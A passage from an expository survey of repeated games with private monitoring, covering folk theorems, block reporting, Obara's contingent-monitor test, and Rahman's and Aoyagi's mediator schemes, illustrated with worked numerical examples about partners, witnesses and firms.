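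For example, suppose the circumstance is good with probability 0.8 if both partners work and 0.5 if one shirks, and that a worker misreads it 2 percent of the time and a shirker 20 percent. When the other partner works, a worker expects the other to see a good signal with probability 0.975 after seeing a good signal himself and 0.092 after a bad one. For a shirker, these probabilities are 0.788 and 0.212. A worker can therefore predict the other's report better, and his honest report matches it at least 90 percent of the time. A shirker can expect a match at most 79 percent of the time, whatever he reports. The partners can therefore use mismatches as evidence of both shirking and lying.

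Only one of the players whose payoffs the group wants to raise has to meet this condition, if the others' deviations can be detected with everyone else's play held fixed. Obara's theorem covers two players, but only if they report once in many periods.

*The Nash Threats Folk Theorem With Communication and Approximate Common Knowledge* (Fudenberg and Levine 2002; journal version 2007) studies two players who report every period. It assumes that information is almost public, meaning that two honest reports agree with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the players do. It also assumes that, whichever signal a player sees, the other player is more likely to send the matching report than any other. The players can send broad reports, such as ranges of output, to make agreement more likely. The probabilities of matching reports must also satisfy pairwise full rank, so that the group can tell one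 player's deviations in action from the other's. Independent signals fail the matching condition unless they are perfectly accurate.

Fudenberg and Levine begin with an equilibrium of the corresponding game in which both players see the same signal. If the two reports agree, the players treat the shared report as that signal and almost always carry on as the equilibrium prescribes. If the reports differ, the players use a random draw that both can see. With a small probability they switch forever to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and otherwise they carry on as if they had agreed on a report drawn at random.

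The threat can be mild because players gain little by lying. In the public game, continuation payoffs differ across signals only by an amount proportional to 1 − δ. A player who lies to steer play toward a better continuation gains at most that much, but the lie raises the probability of disagreement by a fixed amount. A switching probability that is also proportional to 1 − δ is therefore enough to deter lying.

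The payoff lost to punishment depends on how often honest players disagree. Suppose there are two possible reports, each player's report matches the other's 98 percent of the time after either signal, and a lie can gain at most 1 in units of today's payoff. A lie raises the probability of disagreement from 0.02 to 0.98, so a joint punishment of 1/0.96, or 1.04, deters it. Since honest players disagree 2 percent of the time, the punishment lowers each player's payoff by 0.021 per period. This loss shrinks when signals match more closely, but not when players are more patient. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, as ε goes to zero, equally patient players can come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above those of the Nash equilibrium.

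Two players need a joint punishment here because they cannot trace a false report to one of them. Either player can ignore the signals and send reports at random with the usual frequencies, which Fudenberg and Levine call "faking the marginal." Whether Ann or Ben does this, the two reports become independent, and each pair of reports has the same probability in both cases. A transfer from one to the other would therefore reward one of the possible liars, as in the joint-project example. With a third player, Carol, correlation can also show who lied, because her report stays correlated with Ben's when Ann fakes hers and with Ann's when Ben fakes his.

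In larger groups, a single report may matter so little that a player gains little by lying. In a 2005 paper, McLean and colleagues have the group combine all reports into one public signal and act on that. They call a player informationally small if the player's own signal is unlikely to have much effect on the combined one. Suppose everyone reads the same hidden circumstance correctly with probability 0.9, and the group acts on the majority report. One member's report changes the result only if the others split evenly, which happens 18 percent of the time in a group of three, 5 percent in a group of five and less than half of 1 percent in a group of nine. But each member's reading is still a good guide to what the majority will report, so a small penalty for differing from the majority outweighs the small gain from lying.

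Players can impose even a small penalty only by changing continuation payoffs, and that change may give someone a reason to deviate from the original equilibrium. McLean and colleagues therefore start from equilibria of the public game in which every deviation, after any history, lowers the deviator's payoff by more than a fixed amount. These remain equilibria after small changes to the continuation payoffs, including those that the penalties require.

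### Witnesses with nothing at stake

In the three-partner scheme, Ann's continuation payoff is the same whatever she reports. She has no reason to lie, but honesty is only a weak best response, as Naghizadeh and Liu note of Kandori and Matsushima's construction. A system of punishment that depends on indifferent people being honest looks fragile. If accusing people makes Ann slightly uncomfortable, or if she likes Ben, she will report a good signal every time, and Ben will have no reason to work. Carol, who gains 3.33 whenever Ann reports a bad signal about Ben, could also pay Ann a small amount to accuse him.

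With independent signals, no scheme can give Ann a strict incentive to report honestly after both good and bad signals. Her signal gives her no information about what the others will report, so the expected payoff from each report is the same whichever signal she saw. If one report has a higher expected payoff, she prefers it after either signal. She therefore reports honestly in both cases only if the two reports have the same expected payoff.

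McLean and colleagues address this weakness in their later paper on uniformly strict equilibria. In such an equilibrium, after every public record, a player whose deviation in action or report changes anything of consequence loses at least a fixed amount η, in units of today's payoff. Reports that affect nobody's future are exempt. Because every consequential lie now brings this loss, a small dislike of accusing people, or a small bribe, no longer changes what anyone does.

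They prove a folk theorem for these equilibria when all players' reports together make deviations detectable and identifiable, with the others' play held fixed. As explained in the previous section, deviations that lower the deviator's current payoff enough are exempt. The conditions are weaker than Kandori and Matsushima's for deviations in action, but not for false reports. With independent signals, Ann can ignore what she saw and report "bad" at random 20 percent of the time. This leaves the probabilities of all reports unchanged and does not lower her current payoff, so it violates the detectability condition for any positive η. The three-partner example therefore satisfies Kandori and Matsushima's conditions but not these. With two players, such random reporting violates the conditions even when the signals are correlated. Where cooperation depends on reports, the theorem needs at least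 three players and correlated signals.

When Ann's and Carol's signals about Ben are correlated as in the table above, the partners can add the scoring rule to the transfers. If they charge Ann 0.4 times her penalty, a lie about Ben costs her 0.1 when she tells it. When she is honest, she pays about 0.05 per period on average. This charge should go to Ben, because if it went to Carol, she would gain by contradicting Ann. Ben then has some interest in making the two disagree, and the partners may have to raise his own payments slightly to offset it. Kandori and Matsushima had already proposed scoring rules, but McLean and colleagues point out that in Kandori and Matsushima's folk theorem the strict incentive to tell the truth shrinks to zero where the group holds a player to the minmax payoff.

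The theorems differ in how many players they need and in how low a payoff the group can impose:

| Theorem | Players | What the signals or reports must do | Payoffs reached by patient players | Why players report honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandori and Matsushima | Three or more | For every pair, the other players' signals detect deviations and tell the two apart | All those above the minmax payoffs | Their own report does not affect their payoff |
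| Ben-Porath and Kahneman | Three or more | At least two others see each player's action exactly | All those above the minmax payoffs | A lie contradicts the other witness |
| Obara | Two or more | For at least one player, no deviation produces the beliefs of an honest, obedient player | Those above a Nash equilibrium of the stage game | A lie looks odd beside the other reports |
| Fudenberg and Levine | Two | Reports nearly always agree, and agreed reports tell the two players' deviations apart | Approximately those above a Nash equilibrium | A lie risks a disagreement that hurts both |
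| McLean and colleagues, strict equilibria | Three or more when play depends on reports | All reports together make deviations in action and report detectable and identifiable | Those above the pure-strategy minmax payoffs | Every consequential lie costs at least η |

Except for Fudenberg and Levine's, these theorems concern payoffs that the players can achieve, exactly or as closely as they like, as δ approaches 1. Kandori and Matsushima, Obara, and McLean and colleagues also assume that the group can vary each player's payoff separately.

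Requiring strict incentives can raise the floor on payoffs. A player who randomizes must be indifferent between two actions, so strict incentives force punishers to use fixed actions, which can be much less effective. In matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, an opponent who chooses heads or tails at random holds a player to an average of 0. If the opponent must choose one side for certain and the player can predict which, the player gets 1. Among the three partners, fixed actions punish as well as random ones, so the floor does not change.

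Each player's action must also beat every alternative by at least η both when the player gets the highest payoff in the game and when the others are punishing the player as hard as they can. The group cannot supply a missing incentive at the highest payoff, because it has no further reward to offer, and a punishment would sometimes fall on an innocent player and lower the average payoff. The three partners meet this requirement for any η up to 1, because a lone shirker gets 2 and would get 1 by working, and a player whose partners both shirk gets 0 by shirking and −1 by working. In games with a near tie in either situation, the strict equilibria do not reach the highest or lowest payoff. Weaker conditions suffice if η may shrink as the players become more patient.

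The protection is also limited in size. A loss of η today lowers the average payoff by only (1 − δ)η, which is 0.001 when η is 0.1 and δ is 0.99. McLean and colleagues show that if the required loss in average payoff shrinks more slowly than 1 − δ, no equilibrium of this kind exists once δ is close enough to 1. A stronger deterrent would require larger differences in continuation payoffs, which the players cannot maintain after every possible record. Strict incentives can therefore outweigh a single bribe to a witness, but not the same bribe paid in every later period.

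## Reporting only at the end of a block

Two partners have no third person to receive their transfers, and in the joint-project example nobody can tell which worker should pay. In both cases, players must rely on joint punishments, which lower their payoffs every period however patient they are. They can make this loss very small by keeping their signals to themselves for many periods and then reporting them all at once.

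### The cost of a punishment

Suppose that a bad signal about a player has probability p if the player obeys and a higher probability q if the player deviates, and that deviating brings a gain of g today. After every bad signal the player loses F, in units of today's payoff, and nobody else gains it. This deters the deviation if (q − p)F ≥ g, so the smallest punishment that works is g/(q − p). An obedient player still suffers it with probability p, which costs the player

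pg/(q − p) = g/(q/p − 1)

per period. In the partner-signal example this is the loss of 0.67, out of a payoff of 1, that Ann and Ben faced earlier.

The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so patience alone does not reduce the loss. The signals affect the loss only through the ratio q/p. If shirking made a bad signal ten times as likely, instead of 2.5 times, the loss would be 0.11.

### One punishment per block

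Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, studied partners who learn the signals late and in batches, and found that the delay can reduce the payoffs lost to punishment. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, let the players create the delay themselves by holding back their reports.

Suppose Ann and Ben do this for T periods. Each writes down the signals about the other, and at the end of the block they announce their lists simultaneously. Ben loses F only if all T of Ann's signals about him were bad, and the same rule applies to Ann. If Ben works throughout, this happens with probability 0.2^T. If he shirks once, one of the factors of 0.2 becomes 0.5, so the probability rises by 0.2^(T−1) × 0.3. To outweigh his gain of 1, the punishment must be at least

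F = 1/(0.2^(T−1) × 0.3).

An obedient Ben therefore expects to lose 0.2^T × F = 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. This is the same loss as before, but he now bears it once per block, so with T = 10 it is about 0.07 per period, ignoring discounting inside the block. Ben does not gain by shirking several times either, because each further shirk multiplies a probability that he has already raised. The second shirk raises his expected loss by 2.5 and the third by 6.25, while each gains him only 1.

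The same method works for the joint project. Player 3 keeps the outcomes secret for ten periods, and players 1 and 2 are both worse off afterwards only if all ten were failures. This reduces each player's loss from 0.67 per period to about 0.07. The method works without identifying which of the two shirked, as long as player 3's own payoff does not depend on the report.

The drawback is that the punishment, F, must be large. Ben can lose at most the value of cooperation to him in all future periods, so F cannot exceed that amount. The last column of the table shows the patience needed to satisfy this limit.

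| Periods in the block | Loss per period | Punishment needed, in units of today's payoff | Lowest δ that makes it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 17 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2,083 | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 6.5 million | 0.99999986 |

At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, Ben would be patient enough for the ten-period block only if each period lasted about a minute and a half.

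A test that counts bad signals needs a much smaller maximum punishment. Chan and Zhang (2019), in *Self-Evident Events and the Value of Linking*, describe a rule under which the punishment grows in proportion to the number of bad signals above a threshold. Take a block of 100 periods and a threshold of 20, the number of bad signals expected if Ben obeys. An extra bad signal raises his punishment only about half the time, so the punishment for each signal above the threshold must be 6.4, roughly twice the usual 3.3. If he works throughout, the count exceeds 20 by 1.6 on average, so he loses about 10 per block, or 0.10 per period. The largest possible punishment is 80 × 6.4, or about 513, and a δ of roughly 0.998 is enough. As the block gets longer, the loss per period shrinks more slowly than under the earlier rule, in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/T. But the largest punishment grows only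 in proportion to T, whereas under the earlier rule it grows fivefold with every added period.

Compte proved a folk theorem using block reporting. He treated one block as a game with side payments whose weighted total can never be positive, and considered the highest weighted sum of payoffs the players could reach in it. These maximums, for all possible weights, describe what very patient players can achieve by reporting every T periods. With three or more players, Compte obtained the payoffs above those of a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. With two, his result is weaker, but the players can almost always approximate an efficient outcome.

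According to Obara, Compte's theorem requires signals that are independent given the actions. It also requires, for each player, two groups of witnesses that share no members and can each detect that player's deviations. When one player's payment goes to another, the players can then rely on witnesses other than those two.

### Why the players must not learn the count early

Ben has a reason to work only while he does not know how he is doing. If he could see Ann's signals about him as they arrived, he would know after a single good signal that he had escaped punishment under the ten-period rule, and he would shirk for the rest of the block. This would happen after the first period 80 percent of the time.

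When both partners see the same signals, no cleverer rule reduces the loss. Chan and Zhang show why with two periods. Ben must have a reason to work in the second period whatever happened in the first, and giving him one means an expected loss of at least 0.67. He also needs a reason to work in the first period, so a bad first signal must leave him at least 3.33 worse off than a good one. His expected loss is therefore at least 0.67 after a good first signal and at least 4 after a bad one. A bad signal has probability 0.2, so his average loss is at least 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.33, exactly twice the one-period loss.

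Ann doesn't want to tell Ben about a good signal early, because he would then stop working and she would get −1 instead of 1. She would therefore claim that all her signals had been bad, whether or not they had, and Ben would learn nothing from her. A more serious difficulty is that Ben may learn something from his own signals.

Suppose the two partners' signals about each other are as strongly correlated as Ann's and Carol's signals about Ben were in the previous section, perhaps because a busy week makes both partners look idle. When both work, Ann's signal about Ben is bad with probability 0.2. If Ben gets a good signal about Ann, that probability falls to 0.1, and if he gets a bad one, it rises to 0.6. After five good signals, the chance that all of Ann's signals are bad is one thirty-second of what it was at the start. If Ben shirks in the sixth period, he gains 1 and raises his expected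 loss from punishment by only about 0.03.

The partners could raise the punishment until it deterred Ben even after the most reassuring signals. If he has seen nine good signals before the tenth period, the punishment would have to be 2⁹, or 512, times larger. But it would also fall on Ben in all other cases, raising his average loss to about 34 per period, far more than cooperation is worth.

Obara points out that weakening the correlation does not solve the problem, because the block must grow very long for the loss to disappear. Even if a good signal lowered Ben's estimate only from 0.20 to 0.19, the threat would be about 160 times weaker after 99 good signals than at the start.

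### Obara's test

Obara's solution is to judge Ben by a comparison of reports and to adjust the comparison so that his own signals tell him nothing about the verdict. It relies on his condition that no deviation gives a player the beliefs of an honest, obedient one. Let p_M(·|a, s_i) be the probabilities of the signals of some group M of the other players when everyone obeys and player i has seen s_i. Player i has a contingent monitor at a if, for every signal s_i, some group M satisfies

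p_M(·|a, s_i) ∉ R_M(a, s_i),

where R_M(a, s_i) is the convex hull of the probabilities that player i could expect after any other combination of own action and signal, with the others' play held fixed. The word "contingent" reflects the fact that the group may use different witnesses for different signals.

Obara then proves a lemma about bad marks, which the group assigns at random based on all the reports. For any π between 0 and 1, the group can set the chances of a mark so that an honest, obedient player expects one with probability π, whatever signal the player has seen. Any deviation in action or report raises that probability. The proof uses a separating hyperplane to find, for each signal, a score that is lower on average for an honest, obedient player than for one who deviates. Adding a constant to the score brings the honest average to π, and shrinking the scores toward π then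 brings them between 0 and 1, so they can be used as probabilities.

Obara's two-player example, in which a worker reads a hidden circumstance more accurately than a shirker, shows how the marks work. With the same probabilities as in the previous section and a target of 10 percent, the partners can use these rules for Ben:

- If the two reports differ, Ben gets a mark for certain.
- If both partners report a good circumstance, he gets a mark with probability 0.077.
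- If both report a bad circumstance, he gets a mark with probability 0.008.

A bad reading makes Ann's and Ben's reports more likely to differ, but a mark is less likely when both reports are bad, and the two effects cancel exactly. An honest worker therefore expects a mark with probability 10 percent after either reading. A shirker who chooses the best report after each reading expects a mark with probability 27 percent after a good reading and 22 percent after a bad one, or about 25 percent on average. Someone who works but lies about his reading gets a mark more than 90 percent of the time.

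The partners assign the marks at the end of the block, using a random draw that both can see. They can generate this draw themselves by adding random numbers to their messages. Ben is punished only if he has ten marks out of ten. With these probabilities, the loss formula gives 0.1/(0.246 − 0.1), or 0.69 per block and 0.07 per period. While he obeys, nothing he sees changes his estimate of the risk of punishment. Shirking can only raise that risk, which makes further shirking more harmful to him. The punishment is about 6.9 billion, even larger than before, so the example shows what is possible in the limit of extreme patience.

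Since only one player has to meet Obara's condition, the group can test that player and motivate the others with transfers. Suppose Ben pays Ann 3.5 whenever she reports a bad circumstance. This deters him from shirking without lowering the pair's total payoff, but it gives Ann a reason to report bad circumstances falsely. It also doubles her gain from shirking to 2, because a shirker sees more bad circumstances and collects more payments. A block test for Ann alone deters both false reports and shirking, and lowers her payoff by about 0.14 per period. The group's only loss comes from this test, and it still shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

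Obara's conditions hold for almost all signal distributions if there are enough signals to detect every player's deviations and |A_i| × |S_i| ≤ |S_−i| for at least one player i. Three players with two actions and two signals each satisfy this inequality exactly, since 2 × 2 = 4 and any two players have four signal combinations between them, but they have too few signals for Kandori and Matsushima's method. The inequality is harder to satisfy with two players. If both have two actions and one has two signals, the other needs four. The partners with the hidden circumstance don't satisfy the inequality, but they do satisfy the underlying condition, which requires only that a vector lie outside a convex hull.

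Independent signals always fail Obara's condition, so his theorem and Compte's cover different games.

### How public a signal has to be to cause trouble

Chan and Zhang found that in their two-partner example, the loss per period goes to zero as the block grows, unless the signals are perfectly correlated.

The correlated partners now play a block of 100 periods under the rule that counts bad signals above a threshold. Ben is tempted to deviate when he believes that Ann's count of bad signals about him is far below the threshold, because one more would not add to his punishment. If he has seen only 10 bad signals about Ann instead of the expected 20, he expects her to have seen 15 about him, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 15. His low count makes him expect a low count from Ann, but not one as low as his. If both counts are 10, both partners are surprised. Chan and Zhang prove that an unusually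 low count always surprises at least one of them.

They use this to design a side bet. When Ben's count falls below the threshold, he should receive a reward for each bad signal he avoided, so that he always has something to lose. The partners have no outside money, so Ann pays the reward if the reports depart sharply from what her own signals led her to expect. Ben does not receive it if the reports depart sharply from what his own signals led him to expect. In a long block, each partner considers a sharp departure from their own expectations almost impossible. Ben therefore behaves as if the reward were certain, and Ann as if she would never have to pay it.

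The general result relies on what Robert Aumann called self-evident events. An event is self-evident if, whenever it occurs, everyone knows that it has occurred, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Long blocks leave a loss only to the extent that the total punishment must differ between self-evident events. A public signal is self-evident, but correlated private signals usually are not. If every combination of signals is possible, no self-evident event separates one outcome from another, and a long block can remove almost all of the loss. The result requires that a player cannot get better information about the others through a deviation that doesn't lower the player's own payoff.

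Chan and Zhang mention cartel members who see their own sales privately and an estimate of industry sales publicly. Delaying reports can remove the efficiency loss from incentives based on the firms' own sales figures, but not the loss from punishments that must depend on the public estimate alone.

### Very short periods

The ten-period rule needs people who hardly discount from one period to the next. Making the periods shorter reduces this discounting, but a minute of work usually leaves weaker evidence than a month of it. In *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) examined two players who act very often. If their information moves continuously, like a price that drifts up and down (a Brownian motion), they can motivate each other with transfers but not with joint punishments. If it arrives in sudden jumps, both methods can work.

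The difficulty with continuous information follows from the loss formula. Let a period last Δt. The gain from shirking is proportional to Δt, but the change in the probability of a bad signal is proportional to √Δt, while the probability stays near one half. The loss per period is then proportional to √Δt. When Δt is small, this is far more than the value of cooperating for one period, which is proportional to Δt. Suppose, for example, that a bad signal has probability 0.5 after work and 0.5 + 0.3√Δt after shirking, and that cooperation and the gain from shirking are each worth Δt per period. With Δt = 0.01, the partners lose 0.17 per period to protect cooperation worth 0.01.

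Reporting in blocks does not help here if a player is punished only when every signal in the block is bad. A block lasting one unit of time contains 100 of these periods, and an obedient player gets 100 bad signals about once in 10³⁰ blocks. The punishment would have to be about 2 × 10²⁹, and it would grow without limit as the periods became shorter. Rahman (2014), in *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree*, makes this objection to the tests of Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce and of Compte, and considers Kandori and Matsushima's somewhat stricter test only a partial success. He extends the objection to Obara's test in the online appendix to another paper.

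Rahman's remedy, which he calls infrequent coordination, adds up many weak signals into a score and compares it with a cutoff at the end of a block. Each block lasts a fixed amount of calendar time, such as a week, however many periods it contains. Players cannot follow the score when signals are private, because it can depend on what other players report, but a mediator has to hide it when signals are public.

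The mediator does so with secret recommendations. Suppose Ann and Ben both see a public signal, which is good with probability 0.6 if they do the same thing and 0.5 if only one of them works. Each period, the mediator privately tells each player either to work, with probability 0.9, or to shirk, with probability 0.1, drawing independently for each. Ben's score then moves up or down by one step, and a move down counts against him. When Ben was told to work and the signal is good, his score moves down with probability 1 if Ann was told to shirk and 0.454 if she was told to work. In all other cases it moves down with probability 0.5.

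Ben does not know what Ann was told. If he obeys, his score is as likely to go up as down after either signal, so the public signal doesn't tell him whether his score rose or fell. If he shirks when told to work, a good signal becomes more likely in the periods when Ann is shirking too, and in those periods a good signal always counts against him. The chance that his score goes down rises from 50 to 50.9 percent. The change is tiny in one period but adds up over a block.

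At the end of the block, the mediator reveals all recommendations and scores, and a player whose score is below the cutoff loses some continuation payoff. Rahman sets the cutoff low enough that obedient players rarely fall below it in a long block, and that a player who has already shirked has at least as much to lose by shirking again. For very patient players, the loss from punishment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the block in calendar time. It does not grow as periods become shorter, so the same level of patience is enough for all sufficiently short periods.

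Rahman's other method uses secret recommendations to help show who deviated. Together with this one, it gives a folk theorem in the partners' game unless the number of partners who work has no effect on the public signal. When players have more actions, he requires that each deviation's effect on the public signal vary with what the other players do, because otherwise a player could work out the score. The requirement is much weaker with private signals.

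Rahman's *The Power of Communication* (2014) applies both methods to firms that choose their output and see only a noisy market price. Sannikov and Skrzypacz had argued that collusion was impossible in this setting. Infrequent coordination works for some demand curves, but not for a linear one, where an extra unit of output lowers the price by the same amount whatever the other firm produces.

Rahman also needs a condition on profits, because rewards are harder to limit than punishments. An obedient player may almost never be punished, but a reward has to be worth at least as much as the best deviation, or the player would deviate. In the oligopoly, half the monopoly profit must therefore exceed what a firm would earn from its best response to a rival that produces the whole monopoly output. The method also does not deter very small deviations, so Rahman assumes that a firm cannot change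 its output by less than some minimum amount.

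## Private recommendations that test the players

Ann hid her bad signals about Ben because she was sure that he had worked, so she took every bad signal to be noise. If a mediator sometimes privately tells Ben to shirk, a bad signal may be accurate. The mediator can also check Ann's report against what it told Ben to do. Bhaskar and van Damme's traders had to create this uncertainty themselves by randomizing, and nobody could check their reports afterwards.

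### Matching reports with recommendations

Aoyagi builds an equilibrium on this comparison. In every period of cooperation, the mediator follows four steps:

- It picks each player for a test with a small probability η. In most periods it tests nobody.
- If it tests nobody, it recommends actions that give the players their target payoffs. If it tests somebody, it draws a combination of actions at random, with all combinations equally likely, and privately recommends to each player his or her part.
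- After the players have acted and reported their signals, it checks whether the others' reports point to the action that it recommended to the tested player.
- After a mismatch, it recommends a Nash equilibrium of the stage game from then on.

The mediator does not announce tests, and a player can never tell from a recommendation who is being tested. A player may be able to tell that a test is under way, for example when the target is mutual cooperation and the mediator recommends defecting.

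Ann's report matters only when the mediator is testing Ben, so she can reason as if he is being tested. In a test, the mediator is equally likely to have told Ben to work or to shirk. After Ann sees a bad signal, the probability that he was told to shirk is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71. After she sees a good signal, the probability that he was told to work is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62. A mismatch between her report and Ben's recommendation would end cooperation for her too, so she reports honestly, which makes a match more likely after either signal. Ben obeys because disobeying makes a mismatch more likely.

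Ben-Porath and Kahneman compared witnesses' reports with each other, which fails when signals are noisy and every witness is sure that the player complied. Aoyagi compares the reports with the recommendation instead, so one witness is enough and the method works with two players. Kandori and Matsushima's conditions fail if some player has only one witness.

Aoyagi's theorem requires monitoring to be jointly ε-perfect, meaning that the others' signals, taken together, point to a player's actual action with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the others do. Each signal can be inaccurate on its own. If 25 customers each judge a seller's effort correctly 70 percent of the time, independently, the majority is right 98 percent of the time. The signals must also be consistent, which ensures that an honest report is the one most likely to match. They are consistent if they always point to the action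 that makes them most likely. If ε is small enough, sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to any payoffs above those of a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

The signals have to be nearly perfect because a mismatch leads to punishment for both players. Ann and Ben's signals satisfy the truth-telling part of the argument, but honest partners would fail 35 percent of the tests. A punishment large enough to deter shirking would reduce each partner's payoff by 4.67 per period, when that payoff is only 1.

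In a prisoners' dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 1, let x be the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and let ε be the error rate of the signals. Aoyagi derives the bound

1 − 2εx/(1 − 2ε)

for the payoff that sufficiently patient players can sustain. With x = 1, this gives 0.75 at an error rate of 10 percent and 0.95 at 2.38 percent. The argument follows the loss formula for joint punishments. Honest players cause a mismatch with probability 2ηε, since the mediator may be testing either of them. According to Aoyagi, a defection raises that probability by about η(1 − 2ε) when tests are rare. The punishment must be at least x divided by this increase, and η cancels.

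However, the increase is too large by a factor of two. In a test, the mediator recommends cooperation only half the time, so a player told to cooperate is being tested with probability about η/2, not η. The loss therefore doubles, and the two payoffs fall to 0.5 and 0.9. At the 10 percent error rate, the mediator can recover most of the difference by recommending cooperation in 90 percent of tests, which supports a payoff of about 0.72. It cannot go above 90 percent, because a bad signal would then more likely be an error than a sign that the other player was told to defect, and the witness would hide it.

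Extremely patient players create another difficulty, because errors eventually end cooperation. If the mediator tests each player 10 percent of the time and the error rate is 10 percent, honest players trigger the punishment about once in 50 periods. For players with δ = 0.999, this makes cooperation worth only about 5 percent of what it would be worth if it lasted forever. Aoyagi therefore splits the relationship into T separate games played in rotation, so that each period affects only the periods T, 2T, 3T and so on after it. The discount factor within each game is δ^T, and by choosing T the mediator can lower it to a level that still deters defection without wasting too much of the gains from cooperation.

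### Paying a monitor to look

Aoyagi's players receive their signals without effort, but monitoring often takes effort. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman asks how to motivate that effort when nobody else can observe it. In his leading example, Friday can work or shirk, and Robinson can monitor him or rest. Working lowers Friday's payoff by 1, and monitoring lowers Robinson's by 1. If Robinson monitors, he sees exactly whether Friday worked. If he rests, his signal is equally likely to indicate work or shirking, whatever Friday did.

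If Robinson's pay does not depend on his report, he has no reason to lie, but he rests instead of monitoring Friday. A bonus for reporting that Friday worked would lead him to report it without looking. Rahman's solution is to pay Robinson when his report matches the mediator's secret recommendation to Friday. Suppose the mediator tells Friday to work 90 percent of the time and to shirk 10 percent. Robinson receives 1.11 if he reports work after a recommendation to work, 10 if he reports shirking after a recommendation to shirk, and nothing otherwise.

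If Robinson monitors, his report always matches the recommendation, so he earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 2, or 1 after his monitoring cost of 1. If he rests, he earns 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1 by always reporting work, or 0.1 × 10 = 1 by always reporting shirking. He is therefore just willing to monitor, and slightly larger payments make him prefer it.

The mediator does not need Robinson to monitor often. If it tells him to monitor 10 percent of the time, Friday can receive 10 whenever the mediator told Robinson to monitor and Friday to work, and Robinson reports that Friday worked. That is worth 1 to Friday on average, which makes up for the effort of working. By telling Robinson to monitor less often and Friday to shirk less often, the mediator can get as close as it likes to the efficient outcome, in which Friday always works and Robinson always rests. It cannot reach that outcome exactly, because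 Friday would shirk if Robinson never monitored. Rahman calls an outcome that can be approached this way virtually enforceable.

Rahman notes that American airport security already tests baggage inspectors this way, by superimposing images of bombs on their screens. An inspector who is not paying attention does not know when to raise the alarm. Such a test does not have to waste any work. For example, the mediator could tell Friday to change the color of his socks, provided that Robinson can see the color only by monitoring.

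### Which deviations a mediator can expose

Rahman's general result covers any deviation plan. For each recommendation a player might receive, a plan gives the probabilities of each action and each reporting rule, so it can combine disobedience with lies. Let Pr(s|a) be the probability of the reports s when the mediator recommends the action profile a and everyone complies.

If the others' play is fixed, a deviation can be detected only at the prescribed profile, but a mediator can also vary the others' play to detect it. A deviation plan is then detectable if it changes the probabilities of the reports after at least one profile that the mediator could recommend. Different plans may be detectable at different profiles.

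Private recommendations help detect the lie that caused the most trouble under public communication, in which Ann ignores her signal and reports "bad" at random 20 percent of the time. If the mediator sometimes tells Ben to shirk, honest reports are "bad" half of the time in those periods, while Ann's random reports are still "bad" only 20 percent of the time.

The mediator can therefore give Ann a strict incentive to report honestly, which was impossible when the signals were independent and Ben always worked. Suppose the mediator tells Ben to shirk one time in ten. Ann then believes that Ben was told to shirk with probability 0.217 after a bad signal and 0.065 after a good one. The mediator can treat her report as a forecast of Ben's recommendation and penalize her by the squared error, as in the scoring rule for correlated signals. Misreporting either signal raises her expected penalty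 by 0.023, and the mediator can scale the penalty as needed.

Rahman's example with the actions L, M and R shows why it helps to make payments depend on recommendations. L still always produces x and M always y, but R now produces x half of the time if the second agent plays U and a third of the time if the second agent plays D. Suppose the first agent is supposed to play R but would rather play L or M. If the second agent plays U with probability p, R produces x with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/3. The first agent can play L with this probability and M otherwise, which produces x equally often. So for any fixed mixture the second agent plays, the first agent can deviate without changing the expected value of payments that depend only on the signal.

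Now suppose the mediator picks U or D with equal probability and tells the second agent to play it, without telling the first agent which was picked. The first agent receives 12 if x occurs after U and pays 12 if x occurs after D.

- L always produces x, so it earns 12 half of the time and loses 12 half of the time, which averages 0.
- M never produces x, so it earns 0.
- R earns ½ × ½ × 12 − ½ × ⅓ × 12 = 1.

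Every mixture of L and M also averages 0, so R is the best choice as long as the gain from the other actions is less than 1. If the gain is larger, larger payments can outweigh it. A mixture that imitates R must use L half of the time after U and a third of the time after D, but the first agent does not know which case applies.

### Why detection is enough

Rahman proves that strict incentives against all disobedience exist exactly when every disobedient plan is detectable. Let ξ_i(a, s) be a payment to player i that depends on all the recommendations and reports, multiplied by the probability that the mediator recommends a. The payments provide strict incentives if, for every recommendation a_i, action b_i and reporting rule ρ_i,

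Σ ξ_i(a, s) × [Pr(s|a) − Pr(s|b_i, ρ_i, a_−i)] ≥ 0,

with a strict inequality whenever b_i differs from a_i. The sum runs over the others' recommendations a_−i and all reports s. Lies that accompany obedience only have to bring no gain, because they do not affect anybody's payoff today.

If some disobedient plan is undetectable, strict incentives cannot exist, for the same reason as when the others' play is fixed. The average of the left-hand sides, using the plan's weights, is zero, but strict incentives would make it positive.

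Now suppose that no payments provide strict incentives. The inequalities form a finite linear system, and a standard theorem about such systems implies that there are nonnegative weights λ_i(a_i, b_i, ρ_i), at least one of them positive for some b_i different from a_i, such that

Σ λ_i(a_i, b_i, ρ_i) × [Pr(s|b_i, ρ_i, a_−i) − Pr(s|a)] = 0

for every a and s, where the sum runs over b_i and ρ_i. For each a_i, we can divide the weights by their total, which turns them into probabilities. The result is a deviation plan that disobeys some recommendation and never changes the probabilities of the reports. If every disobedient plan is detectable, no such plan exists, so the payments must exist.

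The convex hull condition works as it does for a fixed action profile, but with longer vectors that have an entry for each combination of the others' actions and signals. In the example, L corresponds to (1, 0, 1, 0), M to (0, 1, 0, 1) and R to (½, ½, ⅓, ⅔), so R's vector is no longer a convex combination of the other two.

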